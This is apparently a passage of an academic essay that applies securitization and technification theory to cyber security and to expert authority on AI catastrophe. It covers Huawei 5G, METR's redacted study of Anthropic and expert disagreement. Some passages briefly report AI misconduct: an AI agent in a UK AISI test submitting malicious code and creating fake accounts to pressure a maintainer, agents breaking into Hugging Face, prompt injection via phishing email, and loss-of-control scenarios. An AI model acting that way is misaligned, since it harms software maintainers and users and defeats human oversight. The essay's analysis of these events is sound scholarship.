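Several paths to AI catastrophe involve users. In deliberate misuse, the user is the threat, for example someone who wants help with a biological weapon. Appeals to responsibility will not dissuade that person. Other users can help only a little, by guarding their accounts or reporting suspicious activity, so prevention depends mostly on the company's filters and the police.

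Freely downloadable models give users more power. Once a model is on a person's own computer, its developer can no longer monitor her conversations, and she may be able to remove its safeguards by training it further. The European Union recognizes part of this problem, since its suggestion about tracking and reporting misuse is for providers who keep effective control of a system, for instance by offering it through a website. With downloadable models, therefore, the developer's decision to release them matters most and, after that, the conduct of everyone who has a copy.

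Hijacked agents are the closest match to the infected home computers of the 2000s. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenClaw and the hidden dangers of agentic AI* cites a scan by the security company Bitdefender that found more than 135,000 OpenClaw agents exposed to the internet, many of them with default settings. Whoever takes over such an agent gains its access to files, passwords and open browser sessions. As with infected computers, the danger to everybody else would come from the large number of agents hijacked.

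The user's part is changing, however. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that an attacker could put instructions in a phishing email that make an agent monitoring the inbox download malicious software, without anyone clicking on anything. The employees at UC San Diego Health had to judge every message correctly, whereas the owner of an agent makes her main decision when she sets it up. Advising users makes more sense when they need to make one careful decision than when they need to be constantly vigilant. But the software's makers choose the default settings, and they could protect people who never read the advice. Hijacked agents would also have to do far more than steal passwords to cause a catastrophe, such as disable power grids in many countries at once.

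Users hardly matter if a developer loses control of AI inside its own systems. In *AI 2027*, the decisive systems do their research within OpenBrain, and no customer could have stopped them by changing their settings. The Hugging Face attack came out of OpenAI's own testing. Many of the most prominent warnings emphasize this kind of loss of control, which severely limits how far the concept of everyday security practices applies to AI. Campaigners who accept those warnings tend to approach people as citizens instead. PauseAI, for instance, encourages its supporters to write to their representatives.

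Laboratory staff resemble users in some ways. They can be partners when they notice strange behavior and liabilities when they set up a test badly, as happened when OpenAI's agents received impossible tasks. They could also be threats, since an employee might steal a model. But they are few and specialized, and their employer can train, check or dismiss them without persuading the public of anything. Their routines are closer to what Bigo and Huysmans meant by everyday security practices, the daily work of security professionals, than to what Hansen and Nissenbaum meant. Most people cannot recognize their own lives in the work of an AI laboratory, so these routines do little to make a disaster scenario believable.

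The maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may use and change, are a better substitute. Many are volunteers with no connection to an AI company, and much other software depends on their work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 test by the institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Cyber roundup*, from ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountants' institute, reports that human review was critical to limiting the damage. Maintainers also took part in the patching effort around Claude Mythos earlier that year.

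Drawing on the incident, ICAEW repeats the view that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are very capable, and advises firms to update their staff training. This advice is doubtful for a whole workforce, given how little training helped the staff in San Diego. It is more reasonable for maintainers, who are skilled at reading code and expect strangers to send them bad contributions. Even so, unpaid volunteers are a weak defense against an AI that can invent any number of fake colleagues.

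Users matter most in the gradual scenarios. In Kulveit and colleagues' "gradual disempowerment", people and firms keep handing work to AI that does it better, so the everyday decision to delegate is itself the danger. Official advice does not ask anyone to delegate less for this reason. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in the text that New Business reprinted, encourages organizations to adopt agents responsibly, and one stated purpose of the European Union's AI Act is to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI. As with online banking in the 2000s, governments want people to keep using the technology carefully, which makes sense if the main dangers are fraud and hijacked accounts. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, users who follow all of this advice would still be contributing to the catastrophe.

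## What is technification?

Technification means presenting an issue as one that only technical experts can resolve, and their goal as politically neutral. Official advice about passwords and AI agents, by contrast, assumes that ordinary people can help with security. Hansen and Nissenbaum consider technification a speech act, like securitization. For example, a minister who calls the safety of the power grid "a job for the engineers" is telling everyone else to stay out of it, though she may think she is only describing the problem.

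In this remark, she claims that the problem requires knowledge that the public and most politicians lack. This is often true, since hardly anyone without training can judge whether an encryption method works. She also assumes that the technology serves a goal nobody could reasonably oppose. Speakers rarely state this assumption, and it is often false. Encryption that hides a person's messages from thieves also hides them from the police, so somebody has to decide whom a phone should be secure against before engineers can make it secure. People can therefore object to technification while accepting that a problem needs experts.

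### Authority over the unknown

Nobody has seen the disasters predicted in hypersecuritization, so the audience can't check a warning against experience and has to ask people who understand the technology. Their knowledge takes years to acquire, and it goes out of date quickly because new products bring new methods of attack. Armies and companies also keep much of the evidence secret. Nissenbaum wrote in 2005 that outsiders who follow these debates learn that much is withheld or unknown, and that people overstate or understate the damage for strategic reasons.

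These conditions give computer scientists epistemic authority, the standing to be believed about matters that others cannot judge for themselves. A minister's office gives her the authority to decide how much to spend on protecting the power grid, but she will probably need an engineer to convince people that hackers could shut it down.

But the same conditions make the experts less reliable. An engineer who predicts a national collapse has no past cases to learn from, unlike a doctor, who finds out whether her patients recover. The engineer is trained in how programs can fail, but her authority extends to questions her training doesn't cover, such as whether a foreign government wants to attack or how well a society would cope. Hansen and Nissenbaum note that computer scientists disagree about how likely various attacks are.

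Huysmans described most security experts as invisible to the public. Computer experts have been more willing to speak to the public directly, helped by politicians and journalists who warn of cyber threats. An expert who asks an audience to accept urgent measures is a securitizing actor, but she seems separate from politicians, who want votes and budgets.

Experts also have interests of their own. Willers (2021) stresses the influence of private companies and finds that diagnosing cyber risks is closely linked to treating them. A consultant who tells a firm that it is vulnerable may also sell the remedy, in which case she is not neutral, even if her diagnosis is correct.

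Schwarz (2016), in *The Securitization of Cyberspace through Technification*, applies technification to American policy under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush. He argues that people rarely question cyber security experts because they treat them as extensions of the technology, as if their warnings were instrument readings. This is overstated, because Schwarz himself cites scholars who think the fear of cyber war is exaggerated, and the experts who played the attackers in the 2002 "Digital Pearl Harbor" exercise undermined officials' predictions of mass devastation.

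He also cites an exceptional response to a cyber threat, the American drone strike that killed Junaid Hussain in Syria in August 2015. Hussain had allegedly helped the Islamic State hack the Twitter account of the US military's Central Command. But the United States was already bombing the Islamic State, so the strike is weak evidence of what technification can justify.

### Scientists, hackers and the promise of a cure

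Technification depends on separating good knowledge from bad, because a computer scientist who tests a bank's defenses and a hacker who breaks through them know many of the same things. According to Nissenbaum's earlier research, Western politicians and journalists once saw hackers as apolitical youngsters who enjoyed the challenge of breaking codes, but later described them as thieves, vandals and even terrorists. Some activists have tried to reclaim the word "hacker" for people who hack in a good cause.

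Epistemic authority therefore depends on whom a person works for and whether she had permission, as well as on her skill. This can protect official experts from criticism, because outsiders who know enough to contradict them are easy to portray as suspect.

Official experts also offer a technological solution. The White House's 2003 cyber security strategy warned of grave threats, but predicted that using a computer might one day be "as dependable as turning on the lights or the water". Hansen and Nissenbaum object that this ignores computer scientists' own emphasis on how inherently unpredictable complex systems are. They add that many poor people cannot depend on the lights or the water either. The predicted disaster gives the government a reason to spend money, and the promised utopia a reason to spend it on better technology instead of, for instance, keeping power stations off the internet.

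Their most striking example of this pairing is President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against nuclear missiles. It also shows how experts can spoil the effect, since many American physicists said publicly that the shield would not work.

### Two ways out of politics at once

Hansen and Nissenbaum think cyber securitization is especially powerful because it moves issues out of politics in two ways, which they call a "double move". Securitization removes an issue from ordinary debate on the grounds that there is no time, and technification does so on the grounds that most people are not competent to take part. For example, a critic of a surveillance program may be told that the danger is too urgent to debate and, if she persists, that she doesn't understand the technology.

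Technification attracts less attention than open securitization. Journalists and opponents ask a minister who demands emergency powers what she will do with them, but a change to a technical standard rarely makes the news, even if it has similar effects. For this reason, Hansen and Nissenbaum consider a technified issue harder to contest than an openly securitized one. They also argue that technical language can hide the political origins of a securitization. In Estonia in 2007, even the question of who had attacked the country became a job for people who trace network addresses.

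Technification is easy to mistake for desecuritization, because in both cases people may stop talking about threats. Suppose that, after warnings about a blackout, a government lets its intelligence agency scan all data entering the power companies' networks. Five years later, nobody calls the situation an emergency.

If the government has technified the issue, the scanning continues, and a committee of engineers decides what to scan and how long to keep the data. A citizen who objects is told that these are questions of system performance. If the government has desecuritized the issue, parliament debates whether the scanning should continue. The power companies complain about the cost, privacy groups complain about the data, and the agency has to show what it has found. Engineers still testify, and parliament may vote to keep the program unchanged, but the people affected have had a chance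 to stop it.

Hansen and Nissenbaum are not quite consistent about desecuritization. Early in their article they describe it as a move out of security and into "a political or a technical" logic, but later they warn readers to distinguish the political from the technical. The later version is more useful and fits Wæver's call for "less security, more politics".

Even so, technification is not obviously bad. Governments leave elevator inspection to engineers, and hardly anyone wants a political debate about it. A critic therefore needs to identify a conflict of values or interests that the technical treatment conceals. In the scanning example this is easy, because the power companies' customers might reasonably disagree about how much privacy to give up for a safer grid.

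### Why environmental scientists seem more political

Experts also matter in environmental debates, which depend on predictions about global warming and population growth, and in military debates, which depend on the details of surveillance and missile defense. But Hansen and Nissenbaum think technification has a more privileged position in cyber security than in any other sector. In environmental debates, speakers expect the public to know more, and repeated disputes over the evidence have led people to see some of those involved as political actors rather than objective experts. They attribute the difference to how society treats the experts, which can change, and do not claim that computer security is really more technical or less political than environmental science.

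They offered no survey evidence for this impression. The "environmental actors" they mention may also include campaigners, who would seem more political than a university engineer in any field. If the impression is right, one reason may be that oil and coal companies profit when people doubt climate science, while few large businesses have gained from denying that hackers are dangerous. Computer scientists would then look neutral partly because their findings seldom threatened anyone powerful.

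### Did engineers settle the Huawei question?

In the late 2010s, concerns about computer security did threaten a powerful company. Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, was a leading supplier of equipment for 5G mobile networks. American officials warned that China could use the equipment for spying or sabotage, citing a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. They pressed other countries to ban Huawei's equipment.

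In *Huawei, 5G and Security*, Friis and Lysne (2021) ask whether the technology justified the alarm. They argue that 5G made securitization more likely because its designers meant it to replace separate networks for phones, broadcasting, emergency services and the armed forces, and to control machines remotely. Sabotaging 5G could therefore do more harm than sabotaging older networks.

Huawei replied by offering its equipment for inspection. It had run an evaluation center in Britain since 2010, supervised by a board that reported to the country's National Cyber Security Centre, and in 2018 it announced a laboratory in Germany where officials could read its source code. Huawei was attempting technification by inviting governments to replace a political judgment about China with a technical test.

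The engineers could not provide such a test. In 2018 the British board wrote that it could give "only limited assurance" that it had contained the risks to national security. Friis and Lysne explain why inspection falls short:

- One estimate puts a full analysis of the Windows code at 35 to 350 years of one person's work without a mistake, and a network also contains chips with billions of components.
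- Every software update means starting the analysis again, so a buyer has to trust the manufacturer for as long as it uses the equipment.
- Virus scanners compare a suspect system with a healthy one, but if the manufacturer built in the back door, there is no healthy version.
- Equipment can leak information so slowly that nobody can detect it.

This is a strong argument that inspection can't replace trust, but it doesn't help a government decide whom to trust. The same difficulties would apply to equipment from Huawei's European competitors, Ericsson and Nokia. Choosing among the three companies requires judgments about the Chinese and European governments, the price and China's likely reaction. By admitting the limits of their methods, the engineers left this decision to politicians, which is the opposite of technification.

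Friis and Lysne accept that the technology did not determine the outcome. They also claim that securitization would have failed if a simple technical fix had existed. That second claim is doubtful, since they acknowledge that the American campaign was part of a wider conflict with China over trade and power.

The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (UI 2020) accepted the technical concerns but argued that better encryption, backup systems and a variety of suppliers would protect networks more effectively than a ban. It attributed the idea of a ban to geopolitics, because a ban would make Europe less dependent on China.

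Britain gave a technical reason for a decision that was hard to separate from politics. In January 2020 it allowed Huawei to supply up to 35 percent of 5G base stations, though none near nuclear or military sites. In July it banned the company and ordered the removal of its 5G equipment by 2027. Officials said American sanctions would force Huawei to use new components, which would make its products less secure. This assessment may have been sincere, but the American government had created the problem.

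Norway and Sweden provide some evidence about whether quiet measures are harder to contest. In 2019 Norway required at least half of the base stations to come from countries it had security cooperation with, and stressed that phone companies were free to choose their suppliers. None chose Huawei for 5G, and neither Huawei nor China complained publicly. Sweden banned Huawei by name in October 2020. Huawei went to court and lost, China threatened to retaliate, and even the head of Ericsson criticized the ban.

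This fits Hansen and Nissenbaum's view, but Norway's rule depended on the country's alliances and was not really technical. It was probably hard to criticize because it named nobody and left the final decision to companies, so ordinary administration can keep an issue out of public debate without help from engineers. *Non-decision decisions in the Huawei 5G dilemma* describes a similar approach in Japan, where the government excluded Huawei without formally announcing it and publicly denied a ban.

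Friis and Lysne concluded in 2021 that most of Europe had securitized 5G without securitizing Huawei or China. The European Union has since become more explicit about suppliers. Freiin von Blomberg notes in a student thesis that by 2023 the European Commission had called Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company, "high-risk suppliers". *The Cybersecurity Act 2*, a regulation the Commission proposed in January 2026, would reduce dependence on suppliers controlled from countries that raise security concerns.

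### The politics in technical work

In *Cybersecurity Research Meets Science and Technology Studies*, Dunn Cavelty (2018) looked for politics in cyber security research itself. She searched two large databases of academic publications and found that most work on cyber security came from computer science and engineering. The ten most cited articles in each database all dealt with electricity grids or industrial control systems. These articles treated computers as broken objects and assumed that everyone would benefit from fixing them.

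Dunn Cavelty argues that politics nevertheless influenced this work. The number of publications almost doubled between 2012 and 2014, after Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear facilities, had alarmed governments. The vocabulary is also political, since publications on "cybersecurity" came mostly from the United States, while China led in "information security", the term its government prefers. The timing could be a coincidence, and she admits that she can only speculate about it. Besides, an engineer who repairs a grid without discussing foreign policy is just doing her job, but presenting the repair as the whole answer is technification.

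Dunn Cavelty also criticizes political scientists for tending to treat computers like any other weapon and ignore what is technically possible. A flaw in software exists however people interpret an attack. She points out that a state that wants to spy on or sabotage others needs such flaws, whereas a secure network should have as few as possible. This is perhaps the best evidence against the assumption of neutrality, because two agencies of the same government can both work for "security" while one wants a flaw fixed and the other wants it left open.

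Stuxnet also illustrates how technical and political knowledge combine. In 2010 the German security researcher Ralph Langner concluded from its code that it was a precision weapon whose makers had inside knowledge of their target. To suggest who they were, he had to ask who would benefit. Most people soon accepted that the United States and Israel were responsible, but security experts kept debating this until The New York Times, citing government sources, described the operation in June 2012.

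More recent research finds political choices in routine procedures. In *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, Aanonsen (2025) studied how evaluators score the vulnerability of digital products for European Union certification. She argues that the scores turn contested questions into numbers and favor certain suppliers. Outsiders therefore have good reason to ask who chose the criteria, even if the scores are accurate. A buyer may still be better off with an imperfect score than with none. Aanonsen also interviewed people who work with Norway's national intrusion detection system, and found that its automated alerts created new uncertainties that human operators had to interpret.

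Technical bodies don't automatically have epistemic authority either. The European Union's cyber security agency, ENISA, struggled for years to acquire it. In March 2006 it had 35 staff on temporary contracts and was based on Crete. The European commissioner Viviane Reding later proposed merging it into a new telecoms authority. ENISA survived, moved some of its staff to Athens and gradually established a role. In a 2025 policy brief, Interface observed that the agency's work had grown beyond its original purpose of supporting the EU's internal market, and that politics increasingly shaped it.

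In *Regulatory Security Governance at the National State Level*, Janovec (2025) asks whether experts govern cyber security in the Czech Republic. He relies mainly on the national agency's own publications and interviews with its staff, who are well placed to describe their expertise but may overestimate how much it matters to others. Epistemic authority depends on being believed, so researchers also need to ask the ministers and companies that receive the agency's advice.

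## Does technification describe the authority of AI experts?

Technification describes only part of AI experts' authority. Like the computer scientists of 2009, they often have evidence that nobody else can check. But many don't present the response to AI as politically neutral. They argue in public about what governments should do, and some of their best-known warnings ask politicians or the public to decide.

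Hansen and Nissenbaum thought that securitization itself strengthens experts' authority, because people do not want to leave a crucial matter "to amateurs". This reasoning applies even more strongly to the survival of humanity, but it doesn't identify the experts. Someone who trains AI models knows a lot about how the models learn, but the chance of a catastrophe also depends on what armies, markets and governments do with them, and no single profession studies all of that.

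### How the experts speak

The simplest way for experts to use their authority is to sign a statement. The 2023 extinction statement gave no argument, so its persuasive force came from who signed it. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is more like a scientific literature review. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. They summarize research on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but leave the choice of policy to governments, so they appeal to expertise without claiming that only experts should decide.

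Other experts test the models. The UK AI Security Institute does this for the British government, and companies publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety test results. METR, an outside group, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release. In September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face break-in.

A reader can check a literature review against the studies it cites, but a system card often describes measurements that only the company could make. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated that AI had made progress at Anthropic at least 1.5 times as fast. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI.) Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at publicly released models could reasonably have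 concluded that progress had barely sped up. Using AI every day therefore doesn't help people judge the claim, because they can't use the most informative models.

### Whose goals should AI serve?

Alignment usually means making an AI pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. This definition makes it sound like repairing a fault. To explain the problem, Google has used the examples of a cleaning robot that hides dirt under the carpet and a robot barista that throws the cup because that is the fastest way to deliver coffee. De and colleagues quote both and say that these examples turn an abstract problem into an everyday one. The examples also remove any conflict between people, since neither the café nor the customer wants the cup thrown.

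An employer may want an AI office assistant to report staff who are looking for other jobs, while the staff may want it to keep quiet. An engineer can make the assistant do either reliably, but her training gives her no basis for deciding which it should do. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, made a similar point in his 2020 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He distinguished between an AI following its user's instructions, doing what the user really meant, serving the user's interests, and serving a set of moral values. He argued that because people disagree about morality, they need fair principles for choosing among these.

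Part of alignment is close to politically neutral. The agents that attacked Hugging Face served neither OpenAI nor its customers, and two hostile governments would each prefer an AI that does not deceive them. Preventing such behavior is mostly a technical job, and nearly everyone benefits if it succeeds. But success makes the question of who controls the AI more pressing. In the happier ending of *AI 2027*, engineers learn to control the most powerful AI, and a small committee gains enormous power over everyone else. Anyone who says that alignment research will make AI "safe for humanity" still has to explain why that committee would act for humanity.

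The companies partly acknowledge this. OpenAI has written that everyone affected by AI "should have a significant say" in its development. Google has written that it would be "undemocratic" to leave companies to set the standards for some uses that have a transformational effect on society. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" that sets out how Claude should behave and why, so outsiders can at least see which values the company has chosen and object to them.

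Product releases give outsiders less say in whether a product is built than in the conversation about AI. OpenAI wrote that releasing its products step by step had helped bring more people into that conversation. Customers can complain or stop paying, which gives them some influence, but by then OpenAI has decided to build the product. People who never use it have even less influence.

### Authority in the companies' own words

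De and colleagues used critical discourse analysis, a method that examines how language makes particular power arrangements seem normal. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability". Of the 75 documents they kept, 38 were updates about policies or committees, 28 were opinion or interpretive pieces, and nine offered help or described research. Two of the researchers independently coded samples and revised their list of codes, then one applied the list to the whole collection. The analysis covered what the companies wrote, how they wrote it and what they left out.

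They found that the companies base their authority on technical skill, ethical purpose and formal bodies such as safety committees. OpenAI argued that it had to be at the leading edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This argument is close to the first half of technification. It is also convenient for OpenAI, since it makes building a dangerous technology a qualification for judging the danger. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". Google advised governments not to change general liability rules until thorough research had established that existing law was failing.

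Google's advice is the best example of a political choice presented as a technical one. It sounds like an ordinary request for evidence, but following it also affects who pays for harm while the research is done. If a victim of an AI system cannot recover her losses under existing law, she bears them during that time instead of the developer.

De and colleagues conclude that the companies talk about sharing responsibility while keeping the power to set priorities. Their quotations support this reading, but it is hard to see what a company could write that they wouldn't read this way. They interpret invitations to collaborate as a way of building authority, but a company that refused to collaborate would presumably look worse. They also didn't compare AI companies with others, such as aircraft manufacturers, that claim expertise and dislike burdensome rules. A company can claim authority in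 75 documents without being believed, and, as they acknowledge, further research would have to find out how readers respond.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the research community instead of the companies. They analyzed four settings: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these reinforce each other, so that a fairly small network influences who enters the field, which work gets money and which dangers seem important. De and colleagues describe the result as a risk of "epistemic monoculture".

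If this is right, signed statements are weaker evidence than they look, because people who learned about AI risk from the same forums and funders did not reach their judgments independently. But explaining how people came to hold a belief can't show that it is false. Climate scientists also train in similar departments and apply to the same funders. Besides, the Hugging Face break-in happened in OpenAI's own tests, and the agents did not need to share anyone's ideas about existential risk to carry it out.

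### A finding without most of its evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) depends to an unusual degree on readers' trust in experts. METR found that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding matters for AI catastrophe because AI that speeds up its own development would leave people less time to notice and correct mistakes.

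Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks on the study and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9.

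When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can argue about all of these numbers, but they cannot see a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information, and it removed this evidence, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose the removals and listed what was missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have lost the chance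 to interpret it differently.

Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's finding on bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent research from accelerating further. If true, this is one of the most alarming findings in the study.

METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. These disclosures give reason to trust METR more, but they also show how much the arrangement depends on Anthropic's goodwill. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. That check would have shown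 something about the company's priorities, which voters can judge without knowing how to train a model.

An earlier episode suggests that redactions can change a report's message as well as remove detail. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was true of Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to two or how uncertain it was.

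In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

British legislators then tried to get the evidence. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused to supply the unredacted report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". White also noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just proposed principles for AI safety laws, including a speed limit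 on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic therefore wants legislators to limit the speed of AI research but won't show them its best evidence of that speed.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, 4 December, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but not for withholding them from a committee that has to scrutinize the risks. This answers the worry about competitors well, provided nothing leaks. Anthropic could point out that even specialists have security problems, since attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public AI models earlier in 2026, but Anthropic let METR see the material anyway.

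Hansen and Nissenbaum list secrecy among the reasons people rely on computer experts. For AI, secrecy may matter more than technical difficulty. A committee can hire a statistician to explain an analysis it doesn't understand, but that doesn't help if the committee isn't allowed to see the analysis. White's reasons for refusing were also commercial. The letter did not claim that legislators couldn't understand the evidence, as it would have in a pure case of technification.

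### Published and unpublished weaknesses in encryption

Two sets of findings about encryption show what publication changes. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. An unreleased Claude model had found the results. One paper described a new attack, and the others supported the security of some lattice systems. Anyone with the right software could check the proofs. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack does not break the American standards, though the panel expected the attack to improve. Three days later NIST, the agency responsible for the standards, said it remained confident in them.

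Few citizens could follow the mathematics, but they still had some protection against error or self-interest at Anthropic because specialists elsewhere could read the papers and say what was wrong with them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the other findings, which concern weaknesses in encryption that people already use, but they told the American government about them. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

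These findings raise the same problem of authority as AI catastrophe claims, even though nobody has linked the findings to mass death or a permanent loss of control. The public has to take the companies' word that there is no immediate threat, and it learned of the agency's request from a newspaper.

The case for secrecy is stronger here than in METR's study. Publishing a usable attack before banks and hospitals have replaced the weak system would help criminals, so security researchers have long delayed publication. The need for delay should end once people have switched to something safer. Anthropic has not said when the evidence in METR's study will stop being sensitive.

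The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing the research itself. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, published in December 2026, she supported careful disclosure but argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If two American companies stop looking, someone else may find the same weaknesses and tell no one. This is a strong argument against a long pause. A pause of a few weeks might be less risky, depending on how close others are to the same discoveries, which is hard to know from outside.

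Goldwasser is an expert in cryptography, but her argument depends mostly on how rival states and companies will behave. The National Security Agency, which also employs many cryptographers, reportedly wanted a pause, so knowing the mathematics is evidently not enough to decide which policy to adopt.

### Disagreements about numbers and about politics

AI experts disagree openly about how much AI is speeding up progress. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' study that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic said in a stock market listing filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. But it based this on what it expected from future models and its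 overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

Hansen and Nissenbaum knew that computer scientists disagreed about the likelihood of attacks, but they did not think this weakened technification. They were probably right. A dispute over whether the multiplier is 1.3 or 2 can even strengthen the experts' authority, because hardly anyone else can take part. Disputes about what society should do are harder to reconcile with technification.

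Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan opened a dispute of this kind in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as Anthropic's filing. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defense of the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organizations will determine how quickly its effects arrive. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended tasks.

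METR's evidence does not refute their argument, because its estimate covers well-specified tasks and METR says the link to broader real-world abilities is uncertain. An AI could double the pace of progress on benchmarks while a hospital still took years to reorganize its wards around it. Their argument is weaker against a catastrophe that starts inside an AI company, because such a catastrophe does not depend on other institutions adopting AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did not need wide adoption to do so.

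Kapoor and his co-authors also urge reform of institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. If they are right, the relevant experts include people who run hospitals, power grids and courts, and a government should listen to them as well as to AI researchers. It would also have to settle budgets and priorities, which parliaments are used to debating.

Some of the experts who give the gravest warnings also treat AI as a political question. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed, along with people who have no special knowledge of AI, such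 as Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

A ban on a whole line of research is an extraordinary measure, so the statement fits securitization fairly well. It fits technification badly, because scientists could keep the ban in place but could not lift it without public buy-in. The short text includes no method for measuring that buy-in, but a campaign that wanted to keep AI out of politics would probably not have required it.

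### Experts with employers

People also have more reason to see AI experts as interested parties. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, accepted a job at Anthropic while he chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described the job as a global lobbying role. She saw a clear conflict of interest in his plan to keep both positions.

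The science minister, McDonald (2026), explained in his reply that officials had known about the job since 31 July and had agreed on safeguards in August. For example, Clifford was to withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic. The job became public on 2 September, Onwurah wrote on 4 September, and Clifford announced his resignation as chair on 6 September, writing that he did not want the job to distract from ARIA's work. The government had handled the conflict of interest as an administrative matter for a month, but it became political within days of the news.

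In the same letter, Onwurah also asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient after the Hugging Face break-in. Byrne's committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute to give evidence on 13 October. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists proposed questions, including whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing or whether the law should require it. Technification would have left the question of who decides to the companies' engineers.

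A court may also take some of the decision away from the engineers. In California's lawsuit, OpenAI will have to defend its safety practices to a judge who does not work in AI. Both sides will no doubt hire experts, whom the opposing lawyers can question about their methods and fees.

### What only experts can do

Governments still need experts. In May 2026, METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). The report relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and earlier research showing that people answer such questions poorly. METR's expertise gave outsiders a reason to doubt the company, whereas a legislator without training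 in research methods could easily have accepted the survey at face value.

Excluding experts would also produce bad decisions in the other direction. Suppose a minister had read a headline in late November about AI finding a new attack on lattice cryptography, and she had ordered every agency to stop adopting lattice systems. Those agencies would have stayed on older systems that are more exposed to quantum computers. The panel of cryptographers advised continuing the switch, which was not obvious from the headline.

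Experts' authority is most justified when the question is narrow. METR can estimate how fast Anthropic's research is moving better than a politician can, but it has no special authority on how fast the research should move. Amodei's proposed speed limit would need a number, and choosing one means weighing the danger of losing control of AI against delays to benefits such as new medicines. Experts can describe the likely consequences of each limit, but those consequences would fall on patients, workers and taxpayers.

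### Computer scientists or climate scientists?

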